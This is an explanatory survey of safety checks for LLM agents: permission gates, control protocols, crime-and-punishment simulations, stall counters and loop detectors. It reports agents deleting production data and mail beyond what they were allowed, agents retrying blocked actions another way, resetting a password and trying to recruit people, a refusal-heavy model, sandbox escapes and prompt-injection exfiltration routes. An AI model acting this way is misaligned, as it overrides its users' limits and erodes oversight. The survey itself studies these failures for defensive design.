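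If the file is inside the project, the second gate checks whether the agent has read it in this session. If it hasn't, the harness refuses the deletion. Once the agent has read the file, the harness stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If the fingerprint is different at the time of the deletion, someone else has changed the file since, and the agent must read it again. This gate catches an agent that is guessing what a file contains, but not one that reads a customer database, understands what it is and deletes it anyway.

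The third gate sorts the action into one of three classes: allow, ask or deny. A designer might allow all reading, require a person's approval for any deletion and deny anything that touches a backup. For the customer database, the harness would show the request to a person and wait. Someone has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers, and the safe default for a deletion is to refuse.

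Like the refund loop, Fan and colleagues' harness returns errors to the model, which can then try something else. This helps when the agent has mistyped a path. But after the harness refuses an action, the model may try to get the same effect another way, so the gates have to cover every way of producing that effect.

One of the two deletions was made by a mail command and the other by a web request. Neither involved a file in a project folder, so a path guard would have had no path to check and a read-before-write rule would have had no file to apply to. Only the third gate could have stopped them, and it would have had to recognise a deletion from the text of a shell command.

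### What the checks cost

Shell commands are hard to classify because the shell can do almost anything. A rule that denies `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, misses `find -delete` and a one-line Python program that does the same thing. Fan and colleagues' harness has no separate deletion tool, so an agent has to delete files through the shell, and their read-before-write check is part of the file tools, not the shell. Removing the shell would still be a loss. Even with the full set of file tools available, one of their models used the shell for 72% of its actions on command-line tasks.

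Crane's case is even harder because Railway's API receives requests to read data and requests to delete it at the same address and in the same format. They differ only in a few words inside the message. A rule that requires approval for every web request would constantly interrupt harmless downloads, while a rule that looks for `volumeDelete` would cover only one operation at one company. Railway's own software can identify exactly what each request does, which is a good reason to put the check there, as Crane demands.

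If OpenClaw had asked Yue about each email, she would have faced hundreds of questions, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row tend to stop reading them. A single question about the whole batch is easier to answer, but also easier to approve without checking the emails. If deletions took effect after 48 hours and could be cancelled until then, a designer could reasonably let the agent make some of them without asking and require approval only for actions that nobody can undo.

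A second model can also handle some of the questions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites an experiment in which a control system resampled suspicious actions and left critical ones to a more trusted model. Safety rose from 50% to 96%. Attackers who knew when the resampling happened did much better, but leaving critical actions to the trusted model remained effective.

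Restrictions also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL, another system they cite, takes its plan only from the user's request, so text the agent reads later cannot change what it does. It solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Losing seven points seems modest in exchange for a security guarantee, though an operator with no hostile text to worry about would not benefit from the guarantee.

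The hardest problem is harm done entirely with permitted actions. An agent may be allowed to read private files, read web pages and send messages. Each permission is sensible by itself, but together they let the writer of a web page instruct the agent to send the files out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only safe fix is to remove one of the three. Similarly, a self-modifying agent can make updates that are harmless individually but together break an access rule. Sandboxes can also fail, as they did in July 2026, when agents under test escaped theirs.

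### Preventing an action or punishing it

A permission check stops an action before it happens. Human societies also rely on punishment afterwards, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested whether that works on agents. Their CoordX World is a simulated town of ten agents. They rebuilt it from the published material of an earlier simulation, Emergence World, in which a town of Grok agents died out within four days. Each simulated hour, every agent takes a turn and chooses from 39 tools, including four for committing crimes (punching, intimidation, theft and arson). Agents must work for credits and spend them on energy, or they eventually die.

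The three researchers work at CoordX and designed parts of the system they tested. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported all 79 main runs. Every agent used a Grok model, because Grok's town had been the most violent.

One of their four studies compared punishment with prevention, running each condition five times for three simulated days. In the condition without enforcement, crimes had no consequences. Under punishment, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. In one version, the chance of proof followed Australian police figures, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, the world kept a signed record of every action, so a report that matched a real crime always succeeded. Under prevention, code refused every call to a crime tool.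 One agent, Anchor, had a profile telling it to "manufacture productive conflict" through physical confrontation, so the table counts the other agents separately.

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
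| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row was expected, because the code refused the only four tools that counted as crimes. It blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. The experiment also showed that punishment failed to deter Anchor, the agent that mattered most. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. After proven reports, the offenders committed 61 crimes against the agents who had reported them.

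Few victims went to the police station, so in a further study they could report from anywhere. In that study, 92% of reports were proved with the signed record, compared with 42% without it, and crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, and one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

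Crimes by the other agents fell from 39 to 18 to 9, so penalties may work on agents that have no instruction to offend. The evidence is weak, because total crimes in the five runs with certain proof ranged from 2 to 123, and the studies used one model family in a town with one designated troublemaker. Even if penalties reduce crime, they cannot give an operator a guarantee, because, like soft constraints, they depend on how the model responds.

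The first study, with three runs per condition, also shows some limits of prevention. In one run where code blocked all crime, seven of the ten agents died from lack of energy. In another condition, the code allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. Signing every action, with no rule that used the signatures, left all three worlds unstable. A log of signed actions helps people work out what happened, but it doesn't block any of the actions.

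In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the central server that applied the rules. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 false reports that its side made against innocent agents. When every organisation checked each action for itself against a shared record, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The agents had no way to attack the record, so the study was more a test of shared checking than of its security.

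Nobody cheated in Crane's case, but the division between organisations was similar. Cursor provided the harness and Railway ran the database service. Railway carried out the request but could not tell whether the harness had checked it.

### Does safety need three layers?

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues went further in *Position* and argued that a three-layer architecture is "structurally required" for deploying LLM agents safely. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

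The user layer checks the robot's plan against the instruction, the rules and ethical limits before the robot senses its surroundings. It would reject a plan that left out the water. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present situation. Room 15 turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, so this layer blocks that visit. The functional layer monitors the robot's movement and enforces constraints such as speed and distance limits many times a second.

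Each layer has a contract that consists of an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the layer delivers its guarantee with a stated probability, and that guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Write U, O and F for the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The probability of a safe run is then

P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

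If each factor is 0.99, the result is about 0.970. When only the separate probabilities P(U), P(O) and P(F) are known, the result is still at least P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2, which is a weaker bound. Three layers at 0.99 guarantee at least 0.97, three at 0.9 guarantee at least 0.7, and three at two thirds guarantee nothing. The probabilities are hard to estimate because the steps in a run depend on each other and conditions change. Bensalem and colleagues list both problems as open.

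The operational layer also sets what they call an autonomy envelope,

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H),

where ŵ is the estimated state of the world, L the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. For Crane's agent, the envelope in staging might have been to edit files without asking, to use no deletion tools and to stop for review after 20 steps. An unexpected credential error could have shrunk it further, for example to reading only. This is more flexible than a fixed list of permissions, because the same agent can have more freedom in a test environment than in production.

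However, the envelope is only as reliable as the estimate ŵ. Crane's agent wrote that it had mistaken the volume for a staging volume. A layer that made the same mistake would have granted staging permissions for a production database. The estimate therefore has to come from a source that the agent's own errors cannot affect, such as the provider's record of each volume's environment.

Bensalem and colleagues say three independently certified layers are "structurally required" because the information a safe system must check becomes available at three different times. The intent behind a request is known before the agent observes anything, the state of the world only after it has looked, and the course of a movement only while the movement is under way. No check can verify a fact before the information exists, so they argue that a safe system must check at all three times.

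The first step is convincing, since a filter that reads only the user's request cannot know that a volume is in production. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because one program can run at three different times, just as `permitted` runs before every action with an updated record. Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that such a program rebuilds the three stages inside a single component. That reply makes the claim very hard to refute, because any single component that did the whole job would count as three layers. Independent certification may well be good engineering, since one bug is then less likely to defeat every check, but that argument is separate from the one about timing.

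The division into three layers also comes from robotics. Deleting a volume, unlike moving a robot, is a single request with no speed or trajectory to control, so the first two layers would have covered nearly everything for Crane's agent. The third layer would have been more useful for Yue's agent, which kept deleting for minutes. A monitor that counted deletions as they happened could have stopped it.

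Bensalem and colleagues do not show that every LLM agent needs three layers. They cite a safety benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%, with failures concentrated in environmental and physical matters, and they describe this result as consistent with their argument but not proof of it. They also cite a system that met all its timing rules on retail and airline tasks while checking only at the level of intent and policy. Their argument does support checking an agent before, at and during an action wherever the relevant facts arrive at those times.

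The horizon H is useful whatever the answer to that question, because it makes a long run pause while someone can still intervene. But a checkpoint after 20 steps helps only if the harness has something to examine, and a list of permitted actions doesn't show whether the agent is getting closer to its goal.

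## Magentic-One: a progress record and a stall counter

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system from Microsoft Research that asks the model after every step whether the work is progressing and uses code to count the answers. The system is a team of five agents for open-ended jobs on the web and in files. The lead agent, the Orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, and Coder writes programs. ComputerTerminal runs those programs and contains no model.

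Before each step, the Orchestrator's model answers five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is the team making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

If the model answers that the request is satisfied, the run ends. If it answers that the team is repeating itself or not making progress, code adds one to a counter. When the count passes a fixed limit of 2, code ends the current attempt and has the model write a new plan. This mechanism provides something Wray and colleagues found missing from the basic ReAct loop, where nothing prompts the model to reconsider its plan.

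### The two loops

With invented function names, the design looks roughly like this:

```
while within_limits():                         # code: time, attempts
    facts = update_facts(task, record)         # MODEL: facts and guesses
    plan = write_plan(facts, team)             # MODEL
    clear_contexts(team)                       # code
    stalls = 0                                 # code
    while within_limits():                     # code
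        a = five_answers(facts, plan, record)  # MODEL
        if a.done: return answer(record)       # MODEL judges, code obeys
        if a.looping or not a.progress:        # MODEL judges
            stalls = stalls + 1                # code
        else:
            stalls = after_good_round(stalls)  # code
        if stalls > 2: break                   # code: forces a new plan
        record += run(a.agent, a.instruction)  # MODEL chose both
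return answer(record)                          # MODEL: its best guess
```

The outer loop maintains a "task ledger" of facts, guesses and the plan. The Orchestrator sorts the facts and guesses into four groups: facts it already has, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. For example, GAIA, a benchmark of research questions with short answers that a program can check, includes the question of which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. Here the required answer format is a known fact, the birthplaces have to be looked up, and the distances have to be worked out. A reasonable guess is that Honolulu is the westernmost city.

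Labelling a guess lets the model use what it remembers from training without treating it as established. The team can also answer with the guess if time runs out. The model then writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns steps to agents. The agents don't have to follow the plan exactly, so it is closer to a hint than to the coded workflows at Alibaba.

The inner loop carries out the plan and records the five answers in a "progress ledger". When the counter forces a return to the outer loop, the model considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently. It then updates the task ledger and revises the plan.

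After each new plan, code clears every agent's context, meaning the text its model reads, and resets the agent's state. The only reason Fourney and colleagues give is that the plan may change on each pass. A likely benefit is that agents no longer see the old instructions and their own failed attempts, which matters if errors in their context make further errors more likely. But the agents also lose anything the Orchestrator did not write into the task ledger or the new plan. Chen found the same weakness in summaries that dropped a rule.

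### The counter over eight rounds

The paper specifies what raises the counter but not how a good round affects it. A good round could leave the count unchanged, lower it by one or reset it to zero. The invented run below, on the question about presidents, shows the count under each rule. A dash means the team has already moved to a new plan.

| Round | What the team did | Model's judgement | Count left alone | Lowered by one | Reset to zero |
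|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found a list of birthplaces | Progress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Opened a map site, which failed to load | No progress | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Tried the same site again | Looping | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Put the birthplaces in a table | Progress | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Tried the map site again | Looping | 3, new plan | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Tried another page on that site | No progress | – | 3, new plan | 2 |
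| 7 | Tried the first page again | Looping | – | – | 3, new plan |
| 8 | Found the coordinates in an encyclopedia | Progress | – | – | – |

The count presumably resets to zero after a new plan, because otherwise the next bad round would force another. The rules differ when a team makes progress on a side job while its main problem remains, as in round 4. Microsoft's documentation for a later version describes stalls as "consecutive", which best fits a reset to zero, but it doesn't specify the effect of a good round either.

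Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat*, the released version of Magentic-One, by default makes a new plan after three stalls and limits the whole run to 20 turns. The stall limit may be the same as the paper's, which requires the count to pass 2 and therefore reach 3.

### When the model does not report a stall

The counter is reliable arithmetic on unreliable answers. Suppose a team is stuck and the model correctly reports this in a fraction r of rounds, independently each time. If good rounds leave the count alone, the team needs 3/r rounds on average to get a new plan. If they reset it to zero, the model has to report three stalls in a row, which takes on average

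(1 − r³) / (r³(1 − r))

rounds. The table gives the average wait under all three rules.

| Stalled rounds the model reports | Count left alone | Lowered by one | Reset to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 20% | 15 | 135 | 155 |

The choice of rule hardly matters if the model reports nearly every stall. But if it reports a fifth of them, the two more lenient rules are close to useless, because the run would usually reach the default cap of 20 turns before either rule took effect.

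The forgiving rules do reduce false alarms. Suppose a team is working well but the model wrongly marks 5% of rounds as stalled. Over 20 rounds, the chance of an unnecessary new plan is about 7.5% if the count never falls, but about 0.2% if progress resets it. An unnecessary plan takes extra model calls to write and also erases the agents' contexts.

The model's errors are probably not independent, because it reads nearly the same record each round. If it mistakes a series of fruitless searches for thorough research once, it is likely to do so again, and the count then stays at zero until the run reaches its cap. Some cases are also ambiguous. The agent in the simulated company that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply was following its plan, and a model could plausibly have called that progress. The counter can be no more reliable than the model's judgements of its own work.

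Judging from Magentic-One's logs, the problem seems to have been common. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run and label the faults it found. The most frequent label was for agents that kept repeating failed actions, such as running the same search without changing the query. The next most frequent was for tasks that the team marked as complete without enough checking. The five questions cover both faults. But the labels don't show how often the counter failed, because the design tolerates two bad rounds and a run could receive a label even if it succeeded. Another limitation is that GPT-4o was labelling the work of a team that ran largely on GPT-4o.

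A new plan can also do more harm than the stall. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset the account's password. In a handful of other cases, agents tried to recruit people to help, for instance by emailing a textbook's authors or drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. Fourney and colleagues do not say whether the counter had forced a new plan in any of these runs. But a rule that makes a stuck model try another approach makes permission checks more important, because the new approach may be one that nobody wanted.

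### What the 2024 experiments measured

Magentic-One answered 38.0% of GAIA's test questions when OpenAI's o1-preview handled the outer loop and the coding and GPT-4o did the rest. The best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 40.5%, which was within the margin of error, and people scored 92%. With GPT-4o alone, Magentic-One answered 32.3%. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the GPT-4o version completed 32.8%, compared with 57.1% for the leading system and 78.2% for people. The version with o1-preview has no WebArena score because o1-preview refused many of the tasks, including 26% of those on a site for hosting code.

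These scores are mainly of historical interest, since the models are two years old. Most problems took dozens of model calls, and a task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. Magentic-One did comparatively better on hard tasks than on easy ones, and Fourney and colleagues suspect that the planning and tracking add a fixed overhead that is worthwhile only on long tasks.

The closest thing to a test of the ledgers is an ablation on GAIA's 165-question validation set. Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simple one that only chose which agent should go next, and performance dropped by 31%. They don't say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, but it is almost certainly relative. Removing FileSurfer reduced performance by 39%, which is unlikely to mean 39 points because the full GPT-4o system scored only 32.3% on the test questions. If the validation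 score was similar, the simple orchestrator reduced it from about 32% to about 22%.

That is a substantial loss, but the ablation doesn't show how much of it comes from the counter. The simple orchestrator lacked ledgers, a plan, progress tracking, loop detection and explicit instructions for the other agents. The missing instructions alone could have hurt runs that never stalled. A test of the counter would keep everything else and set its threshold so high that it never forced a new plan. The other ablations each removed worker agents, so they don't measure the counter's effect either.

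### Asking the user

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Magentic-One that gives some of these decisions to a person. The Orchestrator proposes a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit. Work starts only after the user presses "Accept" or types the word. In one example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The user can correct the plan in a moment, while the agent might otherwise have spent a long time searching the wrong shop.

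The user can also pause the run at any point and take over the browser. This can catch a stall that the model has not reported, if somebody is watching. The agent can ask for help too, because the Orchestrator treats the user as another team member. The Orchestrator has written instructions to turn to the user only for clarification or after other agents have failed. This soft constraint again depends on the model recognising a failure. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording by trying the system out, and they note that there is no ground truth for when to interrupt someone.

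Microsoft has since built the design into Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers, and announced a stable release in *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). The developer chooses the agents and sets limits on rounds, stalls and new plans (10, 3 and 2 in the example). According to the announcement, the manager, as the Orchestrator is now called, decides everything else between the goal and the answer.

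A developer can also require the user's approval for replanning. When the stall count passes its limit, the manager drafts a new plan and the run pauses. The user sees the draft, the latest progress answers and a note that a stall caused the change, then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. According to Microsoft's documentation, this review is on by default in .NET and off by default in Python, where the model's new plan takes effect without approval unless the developer changes the setting. Even with review on, the user isn't asked to approve a new plan if the model doesn't report that it has stalled.

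### Ledgers that need no model

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, instead took the judgement away from the model. The task is to work out value-added tax on sales, many of which are between countries. This takes five decisions: what kind of goods or services the invoice covers, which country's tax applies, at what rate, whether an exemption applies, and whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the supplier. The decisions depend on each other in a fixed, known order.

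Santos's orchestrator keeps a task ledger and a progress ledger modelled on Magentic-One's, but ordinary code maintains both. The task ledger lists the decisions that are still open. The progress ledger lists finished records, the results of checks and the number of retries. Models make the five decisions and must return each one as a record with set fields and a reference to a rule. If a record fails its checks or the model times out, code requests it again, up to a fixed number of times, and then marks the case as failed. The orchestrator needs no separate judgement of whether the team is making progress, because each record has either passed its checks or not.

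A record can pass the checks and still be wrong. Santos ran 40 invented cases five times under each of four ways of dividing the decisions among agents. Of these 800 runs, 170 gave a wrong result, and the code marked only six of those as failed. The other 164 had the right form and were consistent with the rules they cited. Santos saw the same pattern after introducing faults deliberately. When an agent timed out, the code retried, and average accuracy fell by at most two points under any of the four divisions. A false record in the correct format reduced accuracy under all four.

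The study also gives no clear evidence that the ledgers themselves improve accuracy. A single agent with the ledgers was right in 72.0% of runs, compared with 75.5% for a single agent without an orchestrator, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy was 83.0% when the work was split between two or three agents, but none of the study's main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

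Santos could leave the model out of the orchestrator because the five decisions and their order are known before the run starts. Nobody can list the steps in advance for the question about presidents' birthplaces, so code can't track progress by checking them off. It can still compare each action in the record with the earlier ones, which is enough to detect that the team has opened the same broken map page three times.

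## OpenHands: detecting a stuck agent by rule

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenHands, a toolkit for software-writing agents. The toolkit's StuckDetector compares recent steps in this way, searching those since the user's last message for signs of a loop. Unlike Magentic-One's stall counter, it does not call the model. It is on by default and can halt the run.

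### Five patterns

The documentation from OpenHands lists five patterns:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row |
| Two steps alternate | 6 cycles |
| The record is too long for the model to read | Repeated errors, no number given |

Some of these rules are vague as written. For example, code can't recognise "progress" in a message without a further rule. An earlier version of the detector looked for three identical messages with no tool result between them. It also looked for six alternating steps (three rounds of A then B), so the six "cycles" may be six steps.

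Everything else depends on what counts as "the same". The first pattern comes down to a few lines, simplified here:

```
def same_action(a, b):
    return (a.tool, a.content, a.thought) == (b.tool, b.content, b.thought)

def same_result(a, b):
    return (a.tool, a.content) == (b.tool, b.content)

def repeating(steps):
    last = steps[-4:]
    return (len(last) == 4
        and all(same_action(s.action, last[0].action) for s in last)
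        and all(same_result(s.result, last[0].result) for s in last))
```

Two actions match if they use the same tool with the same content and the model wrote the same thought before each. Two results match if the tool and the returned text are the same. Errors match if their error messages are the same, and other messages match if they have the same text and sender. The detector ignores event numbers, event timestamps and cost figures. It compares text rather than meaning, although OpenHands describes this as comparing "semantic content".

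The developers had to decide what the detector should ignore. In a 2024 discussion, *Fix/update controller is_stuck()*, they agreed to leave out the process number, which the operating system assigns anew each time a command runs. For a while the detector also ignored whatever the command had printed, treating two results as the same if the command and its exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure) matched.

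### Four short traces

The invented traces below each show four consecutive attempts.

| Trace | Command | Thoughts | Results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing command | `python app.py` | "Run the app" each time | "No module named flask" each time | Caught |
| Changing timestamp | `./start.sh` | "Start the server" each time | "14:02:07 port in use", then "14:02:31 port in use", and so on | Missed |
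| Slow build | `cat build.status` | "Check the build" each time | "building" each time | Wrongly caught |
| Reworded reasoning | `python app.py` | "Run the app", "Try it again", "See if it works now", "Start it once more" | "No module named flask" each time | Missed |

The detector stops a failing command after the third attempt if OpenHands records the failure as an error, and after the fourth if OpenHands records it as ordinary output. The earlier version treated the result as ordinary output when a command ran but returned a failure.

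In the second trace, four identical failures look like different results because the clock reading changes. Many test programs print how long they took, so this is probably a common way to miss a loop. The earlier version ignored the printed text, so it would have caught this loop, but it would also have stopped an agent whose repeated command printed something new and useful each time. A harness could remove times and dates before comparing results, though somebody would have to anticipate every format.

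The agent with the slow build is behaving sensibly, since it has to wait and nothing has changed yet. CleverThis' *session pattern checks*, the rules of another detector, allow for waiting by not counting any shell command that runs `sleep`. But this can hide a real problem. In a forum post titled *Bug*, a user describes an agent that kept asking for the status of a command. The command had finished, but the status tool always returned "RUNNING", and the user had to cancel the run by hand. The agent's record would look the same if the command were still running. A time limit on the build itself would handle both cases better than a count of repeats.

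In the last trace, the agent does the same thing four times, but the detector misses it because the thoughts are worded differently. Requiring several matches in a row can delay detection for a long time, as with Magentic-One's counter when good rounds reset it to zero. If a looping agent repeats its previous wording half the time, four identical thoughts in a row take about 15 steps on average. If it does so a fifth of the time, they take about 156. The rule works better with models that call tools without writing a thought first, because empty thoughts always match. Comparing thoughts may have some benefit, since a changed thought may mean that the agent is reconsidering, but the reconsidering has not helped yet if the agent then runs the same command and gets the same result.

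When the detector misses a loop, the run continues until some other limit ends it. By default, OpenHands allows 500 iterations per run.

Another gap is that the detector expects one action per model call and can miss loops in which each call produces several, as CLFutureX (2025) pointed out in a proposed code change. A maintainer agreed but asked for a log of a real case, explaining that all the rules and thresholds came from loops the developers had encountered. The maintainer also said that the best models "hardly get stuck anymore", but this is one developer's impression from November 2025 and may apply mainly to literal repetition.

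### What to do with a stuck agent

Halting the agent is the simplest response, but it does the most harm when the detector is wrong, since the slow build might have finished a minute later. A milder response does less harm in a false alarm, so the rule that triggers it can be less strict.

Fan and colleagues' harness first adds a reminder to the model's input after five consecutive calls to the same tool with identical arguments. If the calls keep failing, the reminder tells the model to read the error and try something different. If they succeed, it tells the model to move on because it already has the result. The harness ends the run after eight identical failing calls in a row.

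This rule ignores the thought and the text of the result, so it responds to all four traces by the fifth call. The agent with the slow build gets bad advice, since it doesn't yet have the result it is waiting for, but the run continues because the calls succeed. The rule misses two alternating commands, which OpenHands would catch, because they never form a streak. It also doesn't count refusals by the permission layer as failures, so an agent that keeps requesting a forbidden action gets one reminder and can then continue to the 300-step cap. The reminder is a soft constraint, and Fan and colleagues did not measure how often models followed it. They used the same stuck detection in all their experiments.

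With OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, developers can have the harness block a repeated call, stop the run, or give the next turn to a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one. They can also choose which inputs the harness compares and exempt tools whose repeated calls are harmless. OpenRouter warns against blocking without a stopping rule, because the model may keep retrying the blocked call.

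*MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that steers the agent according to what has gone wrong. Several agents share a task, and each works in stages of up to eight rounds of tool use. If consecutive searches return the same set of results, code directs the agent to read a document or answer. If an agent that has searched but opened nothing tries to report that it is blocked, code first sends it back once to read the top result. After the same tool fails three times in a row, or twice for a search tool, code stops the agent from using tools for the rest of that stage. An agent that runs out of rounds or time must answer from the evidence it has.

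MANTA also returns the stored result when the agent exactly repeats an earlier call. This saves money on a repeated search, but it would make the problem with the slow build worse, because within a stage the agent would keep receiving the first "building" even after the build had finished.

A stuck agent can also restart with fresh context, as Magentic-One's agents do after a new plan. MANTA's agents do this at every stage because they keep no private history. Code builds each prompt from shared stores of messages, evidence and earlier answers, so the new prompt leaves out the agent's failed calls but can include what it found. If a search task has gone badly, code reduces the team to the agent that made the most searches, gives it access to all the evidence and prompts it to look for what is missing.

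With Gemma 4 31B, MANTA averaged 74.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 68.2% for the best competing system, though each benchmark had only 30 questions. On four of the benchmarks, removing the step that reorganises the team lowered the average from 71.7% to 60.8%. Huang and colleagues did not separately test the guards inside each stage, so the guards' contribution is unknown.

The MANTA runs also give a reason not to intervene at every error. Of the 450 runs, 61 contained repeated failing tool calls within one branch of the team, and these runs reached a correct answer 5.4 percentage points more often than the rest. The comparison mixes benchmarks of different difficulty, so it doesn't show that errors help, but many agents evidently recovered from them.

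### When the answer stops changing

Exact comparison cannot detect an agent that says the same thing in new words. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares meanings instead. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the writer revises it. After each revision, a small program turns the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between draft t and the previous one is

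d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_(t−1)),

where e_t is the embedding of draft t. The distance is zero if the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops after two consecutive distances below 0.06, or after six rounds at the latest.

In one example, the question is whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer is no. The writer's first four drafts had 16, 82, 110 and 162 words. The distances between consecutive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft.

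Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, but only because the number of rounds is capped, so the proof would hold even if the embeddings were random. An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that revising is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting drafts closer together until they reach a single fixed answer. Shrivastava withdrew this claim because nobody has shown that language models behave that way.

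The claim that the distances tend to shrink from round to round remains a conjecture. On 60 test questions they shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of the runs, so the rule requires two small distances rather than one.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, criticised them and scored their quality from 0 to 1. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which scored 0.670.

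| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full version, which also scores every draft | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best-scoring draft | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed cap of three rounds saved more. About 80% of the distances were below 0.06, so the rule usually fired soon after it first could and behaved much like a fixed cap. Keeping the first draft used the fewest tokens and had the highest score of any practical rule, although the difference in score could be due to chance. The full version used many tokens because it called a model to score each draft.

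Shrivastava concludes from the last row that finding the best draft is the real open problem. The possible gain is probably smaller than 0.115, because this rule picks the highest of several noisy scores and reports it. HotpotQA answers are also short, which leaves little to improve. A long report might benefit more from revision.

A more basic limitation of using the method to detect stuck agents is that the distance is small both when an answer is finished and when the writer cannot improve it, because the answer stops changing in either case.

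### Reading the model's internal state

*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it writes, to estimate whether an agent is looping, drifting off the subject or stuck. Khan and Khan averaged the hidden states from layer 28 of the 42 layers in Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model, over the last ten tokens of a step, and trained a simple classifier on these averages. The classifier runs every two steps. If its estimate passes 0.55, code adds guidance to the model's input.

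The check added no measurable time because the model already computes the hidden states. A version that instead asked the model about its recent steps took about 11% more time.

The classifier learned from only 35 examples, of which Gemma labeled 25 as on track and 10 as in trouble. It therefore learned to predict the model's assessment of its own work, which is also what Magentic-One's counter depends on. In cross-validation, it ranked a troubled step above a healthy one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was the best result from four layers, and it rests on only ten troubled examples. A later round of data collection produced only three, too few to calculate the figure.

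Khan and Khan tested the classifier on six reasoning tasks of six steps each, such as discussing the liar paradox or choosing a database, with three runs per task in each condition. On average, the companion improved quality by 0.47 standard deviations. The effect was +2.04 on the liar paradox, −0.82 on the ship of Theseus and zero on two other tasks. These numbers are weak evidence, because Gemma graded its own answers and the classifier was trained on tasks from the same set. In some experiments, quality was as good as or better than normal even though the companion never intervened, which suggests random variation between runs was large.

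Khan and Khan recommend leaving the companion off for structured tasks, where they report a mean effect of zero. However, the effects they list for the two structured tasks are 0.00 and +0.73, which average about +0.37. They present the work as a feasibility study, and it shows that the check can run with little overhead. It is still unknown whether the check detects stuck agents reliably. The check also requires access to hidden states, which providers of closed models generally do not offer.

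### Counting new documents

There is much more data on research agents, which answer a question by running many searches. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg et al., 2026) followed seven of them search by search. Most found little that was new and relevant after the first several searches but kept going. In one run, the agent could have answered after 8 iterations but took 23.

Soudani and colleagues measure this with document novelty, the share of a search's results that the agent has not seen before:

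Nov_t = |D_t \ D_(1:t−1)| / |D_t|,

where D_t is the set of documents from search t and D_(1:t−1) contains all the earlier ones. If a search returns five documents and the agent has already seen four, its novelty is 0.2. Novelty doesn't depend on how the agent words its queries or thoughts, so rewording them cannot hide a loop. An agent that keeps finding new but useless documents does score well, however.

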